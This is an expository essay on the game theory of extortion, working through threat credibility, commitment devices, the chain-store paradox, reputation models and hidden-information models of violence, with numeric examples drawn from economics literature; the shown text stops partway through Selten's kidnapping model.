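# Why extortionists must sometimes carry out their threats

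## Why a threat to harm is hard to believe

Extortion means demanding something from someone and threatening harm if they refuse. Kidnappers, protection rackets and ransomware gangs all use it, and economists have studied it since the 1950s as a form of bargaining. It is an odd form of bargaining because carrying out the threat usually has a downside for the extortionist, if only the risk of a longer prison sentence. Once the target (the party facing the demand) has refused, inflicting the harm brings no payment, so an extortionist who weighs the consequences at that point should not carry out the threat. A target who expects this should refuse in the first place, yet in practice people do pay.

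In December 1958, a "little old lady" put a six-ounce glass of colourless liquid on a New York bank teller's ledge and passed him a note. In it she claimed that the liquid was acid and that she had two men in the bank, and she demanded all the fives, tens and twenties. He gave her $3,420. The mathematician Bill Casselman retells the story in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, taking it from a 1959 lecture by Ellsberg, a young economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Slate's *The art of blackmail* (2013) explains how the teller might have reasoned instead. If he refused, her best move was to pick up the glass and try another bank, because throwing the acid would get her no money and a longer prison sentence. When she was arrested during a second robbery, the glass held tap water.

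The case is an imperfect test because the money belonged to the bank, so the teller had little to lose by handing it over. But the reasoning he could have used applies just as well to someone paying with their own money.

### Threats, warnings and offers

Lawyers classify these threats by the type of harm. Shavell, in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, uses "blackmail" for threats to expose information, "extortion" for threats of future injury to a person or their property, and "robbery" for threats of immediate violence. Ellsberg called all of these "blackmail". The crimes share the same incentive problem, so one word can cover them all, and "extortion" is less confusing than "blackmail".

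In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a declaration that the speaker will respond to the other party's misbehavior by doing something he would at that point plainly prefer not to do. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, that is a threat. To make a warning work, the speaker only has to show what his interests are, whereas a threat works only if the listener believes he will act against them.

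Extortion also has to be distinguished from ordinary trade, where "pay me or you won't get the car" likewise attaches a consequence to a demand. The usual test is to ask what would have happened with no proposal. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent harmful threats, defines trade as a change that leaves both parties better off than this default, and extortion as a threat to push the other party below it unless they hand something over. A buyer who turns down the car is back where he started, while a shopkeeper who turns down "protection" may end up with a burnt shop. The default is not always obvious, though. The same essay considers a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. For an egoist who would by default walk past, that law is technically extortion, although most people have good reason to want it.

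### A demand of 10, a harm of 50, a cost of 5

Suppose an extortionist demands 10 and threatens a harm that would cost the target 50. Executing the threat, meaning inflicting the harm, would cost the extortionist 5. The target chooses whether to pay, and then the extortionist chooses whether to execute the threat. Nobody else is watching, and the two will never meet again.

| Outcome | Extortionist | Target |
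|---|---|---|
| Target pays, no harm follows | +10 | −10 |
| Target refuses, no harm follows | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, extortionist executes | −5 | −50 |

According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an extortionist normally likes being paid best and carrying out the threat least, while the target would most like to be left alone but would rather pay than suffer the harm.

Solving such a game means starting from the last decision and working back. If the target refuses, the extortionist can carry out the threat and lose 5, or leave and lose nothing, and so leaves. The target can predict this, and refuses because refusing loses nothing while paying loses 10. An extortionist who can predict the refusal has no reason to make the threat.

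An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. The game has a second equilibrium, in which the extortionist plans to execute the threat after any refusal and the target pays. The target does not gain by refusing, because it would then lose 50. The extortionist does not gain by dropping the plan, because it never has to execute the threat as long as the target pays. Game theorists discard this equilibrium because the extortionist would abandon the plan if the target did refuse. Working backwards leaves only equilibria in which every party would take every step it plans, including the steps that never come up. These equilibria are called "subgame perfect".

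As Casselman explains it, Ellsberg's critical probability is how likely a target must think it is that the extortionist will carry out the threat before paying makes sense. If the target puts that likelihood at *p*, the target loses 50*p* on average by refusing and 10 by paying, and so should pay when *p* is above 10/50, or 20 per cent. A threat is credible when the target thinks execution is likely enough that paying is better than refusing.

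Twenty per cent is a fairly low threshold, and the extortionist can reduce it to 2 per cent by asking for 1 instead of 10, or by threatening a harm of 500. Neither change helps in the game above, where *p* is exactly zero. But *p* is zero only because the target is certain that the extortionist would lose by carrying out the threat and is sensible enough not to do it. Few people are certain of that about a stranger with a glass of acid. A modest demand backed by a horrible harm needs only a little doubt to work, which is probably the best explanation of what happened at the teller's window.

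Whether a threat is believable depends on whether the extortionist, at the last step, would rather carry it out than not. The target's losses do not enter into that comparison, so the threat here fails even though it would hurt the target ten times as much as the extortionist. Schelling rejected the common intuition that a threat is believable when it would hurt the target more, and so does the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) in *National Security Strategy*.

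### Coming back for more

An extortionist who fails once could return the next day with the same threat. Shavell and Spier (2002) asked in *Threats Without Binding Commitment* whether such persistence helps. In their model, the extortionist can make repeated demands but can carry out the threat only once, and cannot make a binding commitment to carry it out after a refusal or to hold back after a payment.

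Repeating a demand doesn't make a threat believable if carrying it out would hurt the extortionist. The lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) give the argument. Suppose a target who has been paying out of fear of the threat misses a payment. Carrying out the threat now would end the game and leave the extortionist 5 worse off, while doing nothing would leave the extortionist no worse off. The extortionist therefore does nothing, and the target, foreseeing this, never starts paying. The argument doesn't depend on a final date, so it holds even if the two face each other forever.

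The harder case is an extortionist who wants to carry out the threat, out of spite, say, or because the harm removes a competitor. If the extortionist gains 5 by carrying it out instead of losing 5, the target can be quite sure that refusal brings harm. But payment brings harm too, since the extortionist still gains 5 by carrying out the threat after being paid. If both sides know a last date for demands, the extortionist will carry out the threat on that date whatever the target has paid, so the target pays nothing then. The extortionist therefore has no reason to wait on the date before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier date. As a result, the target never pays and the extortionist carries out the threat at once.

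With no last date, the extortionist can obtain a stream of payments. If δ is the discount factor, the present value of 1 received a period from now, then an endless payment of *x* per period is worth *x*/(1−δ) today. The stream must be worth at least the 5 that the extortionist would get from executing and at most the 50 that the target would lose. With δ at 0.9, that allows any payment between 0.5 and 5 per period. (The lower limit is nearer 0.56 if the extortionist decides just after receiving a payment.) The arrangement depends on both sides expecting that a missed payment would end all payments, at which point the extortionist would rather execute than wait. There is still another equilibrium, in which the target pays nothing and the extortionist executes immediately.

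This extortionist holds off because they can come back for more, even though that ability seems purely bad for the target. A single large payment would not work, because once the extortionist has the money, there is no further payment to wait for. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, make this point about war and appeasement, and note that a number of medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual contributions.

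### Harm if refused, no harm if paid

A threat works only if the target believes that the extortionist will do harm if refused and will hold back if paid. Shavell and Spier's two cases each meet only one of these conditions. If carrying out the threat would leave the extortionist worse off, the target can trust the extortionist to stop after payment but has no reason to expect harm after refusal. If the extortionist would enjoy carrying it out, the harm is easy to believe in, but the target will find it hard to believe that payment would prevent it.

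In the example, let *p* be the chance of harm after refusal, as before, and *q* the chance of harm after payment. A target who refuses loses 50*p* on average, and one who pays loses 10 + 50*q*. Paying is therefore better only when *p* exceeds *q* by more than 20 percentage points. A target who puts the chance of harm at 60 per cent after refusing and 45 per cent after paying should refuse, even though the threat is believable. Fear of further demands has a similar effect, because it raises the amount the target expects to pay above 10.

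Schelling built a small game to make the same point. The target gets 1 if it resists and is punished. If it complies, it gets 4 if the other side doesn't take advantage of its compliance and 0 if the other side does, which the other side would prefer. A threat alone therefore fails, because the target expects to get 0 by complying and 1 by resisting. The target complies only if the threat comes with a binding promise not to take advantage.

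Such promises can be very hard to make. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will identify him. The prisoner would gladly swear silence, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding. Schelling's desperate suggestion is that the prisoner confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each has a hold over the other. Slantchev adds that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds.

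### Ways to make a threat believable

In the one-off game, the outcome depended on the extortionist's last choice, between losing 5 and losing nothing. Schelling and Ellsberg catalogued ways of changing that choice in advance. Anything that makes a party do later what it would then prefer not to do is called a commitment.

The most direct way to make a threat believable is to remove one's own choice about carrying it out. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves the other driver to decide whether they collide. If this works, nobody gets hurt. As Schelling put it, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." But it works only if the target sees the commitment in time, which agents with readable source code might be better able to ensure than people are.

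An extortionist who cannot remove the option of backing down can make it worse than carrying out the threat. If carrying out the threat means a loss of 5, the extortionist can bet 8 with a third party that it will be carried out, so that backing down means a loss of 8. Any stake above 5 would work. But Schelling saw that after a refusal, the extortionist and the target both want the bet cancelled, and the third party should accept a small fee to cancel it, since the third party collects nothing if the extortionist goes ahead.

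Delegation hands the decision to somebody with different preferences. Schelling's example is giving the authority to punish to sadists.

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) also listed irrevocable binding and forfeits, but he gave weight to what the target believes as well. The extortionist can leave the target unsure what a rational person would do in the extortionist's place, can seem irrational, or, like Hitler, can be irrational. In Schelling's example, a man on the porch who threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. The target doesn't have to be fully persuaded, and in the running example it is enough to believe there is a 21 per cent chance that the extortionist will carry out the threat.

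Another method is to leave the outcome partly to chance. Nobody believes a passenger who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", but one who starts rocking the boat is harder to ignore. Schwarz and Sonin modelled this idea and found that it can overturn Shavell and Spier's negative result. In their model, an extortionist who can take visible steps that carry a small risk of disaster may be able to extract a stream of payments even when the disaster would hurt both sides. This is probably because an extortionist who carries out the threat in full loses 5 and ends the game, so no later payment can make up for the loss. If the extortionist instead takes a step with a one-in-ten chance of setting off the harm, the average loss is 0.5, and nine times out of ten the target can still pay and is more worried than before.

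The last device is reputation, meaning what others expect a party to do based on its past actions. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a small claim more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has later claims to think about. Staking a reputation requires no contract or machinery, but it does require publicity, since a retreat that nobody hears about does the reputation no harm. Unlike the other devices, reputation also changes the calculation at the last step, because carrying out the threat can now bring in money from other targets. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* points out that an extortionist with twenty targets to convince might actively want one of them to resist.

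## Reputation models, in which one target is punished to convince the rest

Suppose the extortionist who demands 10, and who would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, now approaches twenty targets one at a time, and each target sees what happened to the earlier ones. If the first target refuses, punishing them costs 5 and brings in nothing from them. But the other nineteen could each pay 10, so the punishment can protect up to 190 in payments. It more than covers its cost even if it persuades only one of them to pay.

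Economists knew this argument from price wars. A chain store that cuts its prices to ruin a new local rival loses money in that town, but it may scare off rivals everywhere else. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that the argument fails if everybody knows which target is last.

### The problem of the last target

*The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells Selten's story of a chain with a branch in each of twenty towns. In each town, one local competitor decides whether to open a shop. The chain earns 5 in a town with no competitor, 2 if it shares the town peacefully and 0 if it starts a price war. The competitor gets 1 if it stays out, 2 if it shares the town peacefully and 0 in a price war. The game is played in one town after another, and everyone sees every decision. Staying out corresponds to paying an extortionist, entering to refusing, and the price war to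 punishment.

When the twentieth and last target refuses, there is nobody left to convince. Punishing would lose the extortionist 5 and gain nothing, so the extortionist doesn't punish, and the twentieth target refuses whatever happened earlier. Punishing the nineteenth target therefore can't change what the twentieth does, so the extortionist doesn't punish then either, and the nineteenth target also refuses. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, back to the first. Nobody pays, the extortionist never punishes anyone, and the extortionist collects none of the 190 that punishing was supposed to protect. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that by this logic, a target who had watched the extortionist punish every previous refusal would still be certain of going unpunished for the next one.

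Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because it seemed far more plausible that the chain would fight early entrants and give in only near the end. Trockel asks what the eighth competitor should do after the chain has fought the first seven. If fear keeps the eighth through sixteenth competitors out, the chain will already have earned 5 in each of those nine towns, or 45. The supposedly irrational price wars would then have earned it more than the 40 it would have made by sharing all twenty towns peacefully.

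One way to avoid this problem is to assume there is no last target. Milgrom and Roberts show that if new targets keep arriving forever, there is an equilibrium in which the extortionist would punish every refusal and everybody pays. This requires the extortionist to care enough about the future, which in the running example means a discount factor above one third. But there are infinitely many other equilibria, including one in which everybody refuses and the extortionist never punishes, so the reputation argument can hold in this model but doesn't have to.

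### A small chance of someone who always punishes

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps the assumption that there is a last target, but its targets can't rule out that the extortionist enjoys punishing. Milgrom and Roberts, writing in the same journal issue, assumed instead that punishing always loses money, but that the targets think there is a small chance the extortionist follows a fixed rule of punishing every refusal. They suggest that a firm might act this way because it has bound itself in advance, has miscalculated, or is run by many people with different aims, and it is easy to imagine a gang doing so for the same reasons.

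A "tough" extortionist always punishes refusal, while an "ordinary" one minds losing 5. The extortionist's reputation is the probability that targets assign to the extortionist being tough. Letting even one refusal go unpunished proves that the extortionist is ordinary. The reputation then falls to zero, Selten's argument applies, and every later target refuses. This gives even an ordinary extortionist a reason to punish.

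In extortion, Kreps and Wilson's *b* is the demand divided by the harm. Here that is 10/50, or 0.2, the same 20 per cent threshold above which a target prefers to pay. Under their rule, a target pays if the extortionist's reputation exceeds *b* to the power *n*, where *n* is the number of targets left, including the one deciding. The last target pays if that reputation is above 20 per cent, the one before if it is above 4 per cent, and the one before that if it is above 0.8 per cent.

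The powers arise because each punishment multiplies the extortionist's reputation. Suppose the reputation is 1 per cent. A target refuses only if the overall chance of punishment, from either type, is no more than 20 per cent. A tough extortionist is certain to punish, so after a punishment the later targets update using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. They divide the old reputation by the chance of punishment, which raises it at least fivefold. One punished refusal takes it from 1 per cent to at least 5, and a second takes it to at least 25, where even the last target pays. So at most two targets would ever test an extortionist who punished every time. An ordinary extortionist with many targets left will spend 5 on punishing a refusal to keep the rest paying, and the early targets can work this out.

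### Twenty targets and a 1 per cent reputation

With three targets left, the reputation of 1 per cent is above the required 0.8 per cent, but with two left it is below the required 4 per cent. The first eighteen targets therefore pay, and the nineteenth is the first who might be hurt.

| Target | Reputation needed for the target to pay | Chance that an ordinary extortionist would punish | Chance of punishment overall | Target's choice |
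|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 17th | 0.16% or less | 100% | 100% | Pays |
| 18th | 0.8% | 24.2% | 25% | Pays |
| 19th | 4% | 4.0% | 5% | Refuses |
| 20th, after a punishment | 20% | 0% | 20% | Pays half the time |
| 20th, after no punishment | 20% | 0% | 0% | Refuses |

The third column follows from Kreps and Wilson's formula. When the reputation *p* is at least *b*^(*n*−1), an ordinary extortionist punishes for certain. Below that level, he punishes with probability (1 − *b*^(*n*−1))*p* divided by (1 − *p*)*b*^(*n*−1). An ordinary extortionist never punishes the last target. For the nineteenth target, *n* is 2, so the formula gives (0.8 × 0.01)/(0.99 × 0.2), or about 4 per cent. Adding the 1 per cent chance that the extortionist is tough, and so certain to punish, gives a total of 5 per cent.

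These probabilities are needed to keep both sides undecided. If the extortionist punishes the nineteenth target, the reputation jumps from 1 per cent to exactly 20 per cent, and the twentieth target is then indifferent between paying and refusing. The twentieth target pays half the time, so an ordinary extortionist who punishes the nineteenth spends 5 for an even chance of 10 and breaks even on average. If the twentieth target paid more often, every ordinary extortionist would punish the nineteenth, and the twentieth would learn nothing from the punishment.

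The same formulas reproduce the example in the original paper, where *b* is 1/2 and the starting reputation is 1/10. The fourth competitor from the end stays out because 1/10 is more than 1/16, and the third from the end enters because 1/10 is less than 1/8.

### Why the model predicts so little punishment

In the running example, about two of the twenty targets refuse. The extortionist carries out 0.055 punishments on average per run through all twenty targets, or roughly one every eighteen runs. An ordinary extortionist can expect to collect 180 per run.

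The extortionist would certainly have punished any of the first seventeen targets for refusing, and none of them refused. Refusals came only from the end of the queue, where the threat is weakest, and the extortionist carried out fewer than 3 per cent of the threats that targets refused. An observer who counted only what followed refusals might conclude that the extortionist was bluffing, because the extortionist never had to punish the earlier targets.

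Making the doubt smaller hardly helps the targets. Each time the starting reputation falls by a factor of five, the extortionist loses roughly one paying target. With a reputation of one in a thousand, the first sixteen targets pay, and with one in a million, the first twelve do. Milgrom and Roberts calculate a similar cap for a threshold of 25 per cent. If the chance that an extortionist always punishes is one in a billion, at most fourteen targets will ever test the extortionist, however many there are. They also show that as the doubt shrinks towards zero, a punishment would still deter the next target some of the time, but the chance of seeing a punishment falls to zero.

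Impatience weakens the reputation effect even more. Kreps and Wilson's formulas imply that an ordinary extortionist with a discount factor below one third backs down at the first refusal, because money from later targets is worth too little to justify carrying out the threat.

Reputation can explain why an extortionist would punish a target who has already refused, which the one-off game could not. But this model produces little punishment on the equilibrium path, that is, when everyone follows their equilibrium strategy. Everyone knows what each target stands to lose, so the targets who would certainly be punished give in. Punishment becomes more common when the extortionist can't tell which targets would refuse anyway.

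### What kind of doubt is needed

The targets don't even have to doubt the extortionist's motives. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two targets and three equally likely situations. In the first, the extortionist is tough. In the second, the extortionist is ordinary, but the second target can't tell this from the first situation. In the third, the extortionist is ordinary and the second target knows it. The first target always knows the truth, while an ordinary extortionist doesn't know how much the second target knows.

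In the third situation, both targets know that they face an ordinary extortionist. The first target still pays, because the extortionist would punish a refusal. Punishing would cost the extortionist 0.2, but the extortionist thinks there is an even chance that the second target doesn't know the extortionist is ordinary and would be frightened into paying 1, so the expected net gain is 0.3. Selten's argument therefore needs a condition that victims of a protection racket would find hard to meet. It must be common knowledge that the extortionist is ordinary, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

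Trockel wanted to explain deterrence without assuming any doubt about payoffs. In his version, the chain chooses its response to each competitor before learning whether the competitor has entered. He argues that the chain loses nothing by choosing early, because the choice only matters if the competitor enters. The competitor can then be unsure what the chain has chosen without doubting that it is rational, and the game has an equilibrium with deterrence. But Trockel concedes that this reverses the order of events within each town, and that order caused the problem in the first place. An extortionist who could really fix the response in advance would already be committed to it.

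Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected that a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of such a model by choosing the small doubt cleverly enough, and game theory provides no way to identify the right one. They had also assumed that targets read punishment as a sign of toughness. Without that assumption, they found another equilibrium in which even a tough monopolist gives in at first, because the next competitor would take a fight as evidence of weakness. They called it "not very sensible", which seems fair, but ruling it out takes common sense about beliefs, because the definition of equilibrium allows it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people reason like the targets in these models.

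Punishing at random is also risky when targets have seen only a few past cases. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, treat a reputation as a commitment that others must infer from a limited number of past actions. They prove that in most games where the two sides' interests aren't directly opposed, the ideal commitment is fragile if it involves randomising, because it sits exactly at the point where the other side would change its response. Suppose an extortionist saves money by punishing one refusal in five, which is just enough to make paying worthwhile. A target who has seen ten refusals, and who judges by the share that were punished, has about a 38 per cent chance of having seen fewer than two punishments, in which case the target will refuse. If the extortionist punishes two refusals in five, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. Muthukumar and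 Sahai's remedy is to move the commitment a safe distance from the switching point. For an extortionist with a short public record, this means punishing more often than would be necessary if targets knew the policy.

### When the extortionist can change the price

In Kreps and Wilson's model the demand is fixed, so a reputation below the threshold is worthless. With only two targets and a reputation of 1 per cent, an ordinary extortionist expects to earn nothing. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, let the extortionist choose how much to demand. They also allow for "crazy" targets, who refuse every offer.

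Suppose the harm is still 50 and punishing still costs 5, but one target in ten is crazy. With two targets and a reputation of 1 per cent, the first target faces a 9 per cent chance of punishment after refusing. That risk is too low to extract 10, but avoiding it is worth 4.50 to the target. The last target faces only the 1 per cent chance that the extortionist is tough, and pays 0.50. The extortionist earns something however small the reputation and however few the targets, because a weak reputation now leads to a low price instead of a refusal.

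With twenty targets, the same extortionist can demand the full 50 from each of the first seventeen. The extortionist punishes every crazy target among those seventeen, or 1.7 on average. That is about thirty times as much punishment as in the model with a fixed demand, and it comes entirely from adding people who won't pay at any price.

The extortionist in this model may also pay the target. Suppose an industry lobby wants a permit from an official, for whom granting it would be as bad as losing 60, through guilt or the risk of getting caught. Without threats, the lobby would have to pay the official 60. If it can credibly threaten a smear campaign that would be as bad for the official as losing 50, a bribe of 10 is enough. If granting the permit were only as bad as losing 30, the official would, under the same threat, grant it and also pay the lobby 20. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that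 lobbies and mafias may differ in degree rather than in kind. They also suggest that this explains why bribes to politicians are often tiny compared with the favours they buy.

The main legal example is Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, who took bribes from some defendants. William Bracy and Roger Collins, who had not bribed him, were sentenced to death after a jury trial in his court and asked for a new trial. The legal scholar Ian Ayres argued that a judge who sells leniency has a reason to be harsh with defendants who don't pay, partly so that later defendants will pay more. Judge Richard Posner replied that having that incentive doesn't show that Maloney acted on it, and warned that automatic retrials could undo tens of thousands of judgments.

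Dal Bó and colleagues say their model settles the debate in Ayres's favour. It does show that the incentive exists even for a judge with a short career ahead and a small reputation for toughness. But Posner's objection was about what Maloney did, and a model can't establish that. The reputation would also work only if future defendants, or at least their lawyers, learned that a harsh sentence was punishment for not paying, and investigators did not.

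### Who is watching

In the models so far, one extortionist faces a series of targets. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong considers different numbers of extortionists and targets.

An extortionist with many targets is the hardest to resist. Proving beyond doubt that they never give in to threats won't protect a target, because the punishment is meant to convince the others. In Kreps and Wilson's model, any of the first seventeen targets who refused on principle would certainly be punished.

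Armstrong suggests that the extortionist would want one target to resist, but that depends on how much the targets would otherwise pay. In the running example, one refusal leaves the extortionist with 190 from the others minus 5 for the punishment, or 185. If all twenty would have paid in full anyway, that is a loss of 15. The extortionist gains from the refusal only if the twenty would otherwise have paid less than 185 in total, or 9.25 each on average. Armstrong has this sort of incomplete compliance in mind. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, an ordinary extortionist never wants a target to refuse. The early targets already expect certain punishment, so they learn nothing from seeing it. An extortionist who wants to make an example of someone must therefore be facing targets who still doubt that they would be punished.

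With many extortionists and one target, the incentives reverse. Armstrong's example is a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. Giving in to one group encourages the rest, so the government has reason to hold out even if it suffers great harm, and a policy of refusal makes more sense for it than for one shopkeeper among twenty. On this account, the terrorists have no other targets to impress, so they gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

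Kreps and Wilson found that their result doesn't change if the same target faces all twenty demands in succession. A group that expects to return to the same government therefore has a reason to punish a refusal, even without other targets to convince. The extortionist must be able to inflict the harm more than once, which the extortionist in Shavell and Spier's model cannot do. A commenter on the essay made the same point with the example of compromising photographs, where releasing one from a set can persuade the person in them to pay to keep the rest private.

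The other two cases have no clear answer. The two Cold War superpowers had no audience of comparable powers, and Armstrong thinks the outcome depended on individual decisions and personalities. With many extortionists and many targets, each side wants to look unyielding to the other, and several stable patterns are possible.

Armstrong contrasts this with what he calls "brinksmanship", which is threatening to blow up a deal unless the other side improves its offer. A reputation for carrying out such threats hurts the threatener, because potential partners will go elsewhere or offer worse terms. One commenter couldn't find a clear difference, since the payoffs look the same, and noted that Walmart's insistence on very low prices from suppliers seemed to have worked well. Armstrong answered that a small supplier with only one possible buyer can't walk away, so refusing to buy from it amounts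 to threatening ruin, which is extortion in his sense. The commenter objected that Walmart loses nothing by turning down one supplier if another will do. Armstrong replied with a case in which the buyer does lose. Checking out a supplier costs $1, and none will sell below $10. A buyer who has already checked one supplier and publicly turns down its final offer of $10.50 will have to spend at least $11 on the next, and accepts that loss to frighten other suppliers.

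A usable test from this exchange is whether the audience can avoid dealing with the person making the threat. Most business partners can, unlike shopkeepers on a gang's street. But if we call hard bargainers extortionists whenever the other side can't avoid them, then the claim that extortion works better than brinkmanship is partly true by definition.

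## Why believed threats are still sometimes carried out

In a reputation model with known payoffs, targets who are certain to be punished for refusing will pay, so the extortionist almost never has to punish anyone. Real extortionists, however, do burn shops and kill hostages. Dal Bó and colleagues increased the amount of punishment in their model by adding targets who refuse every offer. But sensible targets will also refuse, and be punished, if one side doesn't know something important about the other.

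### When the extortionist can't tell who has most to lose

Suppose half of the targets would lose 20 from the harm and the other half would lose 50, and the extortionist can't tell them apart. Carrying out the threat still costs the extortionist 5. Suppose also that everyone knows the extortionist is fully committed to punishing every refusal. A target then pays if the demand is no larger than what the target would lose from the harm.

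| Demand | Who pays | Payments per target | Cost of punishing per target | Extortionist's earnings per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Everyone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | Only those who would lose 50 | 25 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

If punishing a target costs *c*, demanding 50 and punishing half of the targets earns the extortionist 25 − *c*/2 per target, which is better than 20 whenever *c* is below 10. With *c* at 5, demanding 50 is worthwhile only if more than about 45 per cent of the targets would lose 50.

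A target who refuses reveals that they would lose only 20 if the threat were carried out. Both sides would then prefer to settle for, say, 15. But if the extortionist were known to settle, targets with 50 to lose would also refuse and wait for the discount. The extortionist therefore punishes those who refuse, to deter targets with more to lose from doing the same.

The extortionist can't earn more by compromising. He could let targets pay 10 and take an even chance of the harm, which a target with 20 to lose would be just willing to accept. The others would pay up to 35 to avoid the gamble, and the extortionist would earn 21.25 per target, halfway between the earnings in the two rows of the table. Every compromise of this kind earns an amount between those two, so one of the two simple demands is always at least as good.

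An extortionist who knew each target's loss would charge exactly that, 20 or 50, earn 35 on average and never punish anyone. Not knowing therefore reduces the extortionist's average earnings by 12.5 per target. Punishment destroys the same amount on average, because it happens in half of the cases and makes the target lose 20 and the extortionist 5. A target with only 20 to lose might like to prove it, but every target would claim to have only 20 to lose, and people have few ways to prove it, though software agents that can reveal their code may have more.

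Garoupa (1997) studied a criminal boss who extorts the members of his own organisation, and found that the credibility of the boss's threats depends on what he knows. When his threats are credible, he takes everything the members earn from crime. In the example above, even a perfectly credible extortionist can't take everything without destroying some of it.

An extortionist's ignorance about targets doesn't have to lead to violence if the targets can adjust in some other way. *The economics of extortion* (Balletta and Lavezzi, 2023) models a Mafia that always punishes refusal and can see how large a firm is, but not how productive. The Mafia sets a payment for each size of firm, and owners then decide whether to open and how much to invest. Every firm that opens pays, so nobody gets hurt, but some firms stay small and others never open.

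Suppose a firm with productivity θ that invests *k* earns 2θ√*k* − *k* before extortion, and that θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without extortion, the firm would invest θ². Under the payments that are best for the Mafia, it invests (2θ − 1)², and firms with θ below one half don't open. A firm with θ at 0.75, for example, invests 0.25 instead of 0.56. Extortion causes these losses even though no arson occurs.

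### When targets can't tell whether the gang is armed

The two-type example assumes the extortionist is committed to carrying out the threat. A gang may have to establish that commitment in advance by investing in the means of violence. In *The Market for Extortions* (2001), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik credit two papers by the economists Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas, from 1997 and 1998, with explaining refusals, violence and destruction.

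In the 1997 model, targets are unsure whether the gang has made the investment. If there are only a few targets, the only equilibrium has no extortion. As the number of targets grows, that equilibrium disappears, and every subgame-perfect equilibrium involves extortion and some expected loss from violence.

A much simpler game shows why this can happen. Suppose arming costs a gang 60 in advance. An armed gang then punishes every refusal at no further cost, while an unarmed gang can't punish. Armed or not, the gang demands 10 from each target in turn and threatens a harm of 50 for refusing. Each target can see what happened to earlier ones, but not whether the gang is armed.

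If the targets assume that the gang is unarmed, they all refuse. A gang that has secretly armed can then punish the first refusal, which proves that it is armed, and collect 10 from each later target. With seven targets, it only recovers the 60 it spent on arming. With eight or more, it makes a profit, so the targets can't safely assume that it is unarmed. But they can't be certain that it is armed either. If they were, they would all pay, and the gang could save the 60 by not arming.

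The gang therefore has to arm sometimes, and the targets sometimes have to test it. In one equilibrium with twenty targets, the gang arms 20 per cent of the time. That makes the first target indifferent between paying and refusing, and the first target refuses with probability 6/19, or about 32 per cent. If the first target pays, so do the rest. If the first target refuses, an armed gang collects 190 from the other nineteen and an unarmed gang collects nothing. Arming is therefore worth 190 × 6/19 on average, which equals the 60 it costs. The gang punishes someone in about 6 per cent of runs.

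No player in this game is irrational or enjoys violence. Unlike in Kreps and Wilson's model, the theorist doesn't have to choose how much the targets doubt, because the 20 per cent follows from the size of the demand and the harm. Some violence is unavoidable once there are enough targets, because arming brings in extra money only if someone refuses.

Policing can increase violence in this game before stopping it. If the police double the cost of arming to 120, the gang is willing to arm only if the first target refuses about 63 per cent of the time. The chance of violence also doubles, to about 13 per cent. Extortion ends only when arming costs more than 190.

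In *Extortion*, Konrad and Skaperdas (1998) also found that more police protection can backfire, but for a different reason. Gangs may respond by increasing their activity, which Konrad and Skaperdas explained in an earlier version (1994) as an attempt to recoup lost tribute. The 1998 version shows that gangs can destroy property in equilibrium. Balletta and Lavezzi attribute this destruction to the combination of costly investment in violence and the gang's ignorance of what each firm is worth, so the 1998 paper draws on both kinds of hidden information. Konrad and Skaperdas give as much weight to the slow erosion and distortion of useful production as to destruction. They also found that gangs that look ahead often waste less than short-sighted ones.

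Mehlum and colleagues describe a gang that does some of its damage before the target can refuse, to show that it is serious, and then offers protection. The gang loses from this too, because if targets believed that it would destroy property only after a refusal, it could charge them extra for leaving the property alone. A gang needs time to earn that kind of reputation, but some Russian gangs took a shortcut by franchising the name of a better-known group.

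### A kidnapper who may kill for nothing

A lone kidnapper may have no later targets to convince, and yet families pay. Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, explained this by assuming that the kidnapper may not always act rationally. The kidnapper demands a ransom *D*, and the family offers an amount *C* between zero and *D*. The kidnapper may then kill the hostage in a non-rational reaction to a low offer, with probability

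α = *a*(1 − *C*/*D*).

The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, is the chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage if the family offers nothing. This chance falls steadily to zero as the offer approaches the demand.

If this doesn't happen, the kidnapper calculates and always releases the hostage. The police are equally likely to catch the kidnapper either way, and killing the hostage means no ransom and at least as bad an outcome if caught. Let *q* be the chance of capture, in which case the family gets its money back, and let *W* be the family's loss if the hostage dies, measured in money. The family then chooses *C* to minimise its expected loss,

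(1 − α)(1 − *q*)*C* + α*W*.

Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), who restate and extend the game in *Kidnapping model*, give the solution in terms of two critical demands:

*D*₁ = *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*)

*D*₂ = *a*/(1 − *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*)

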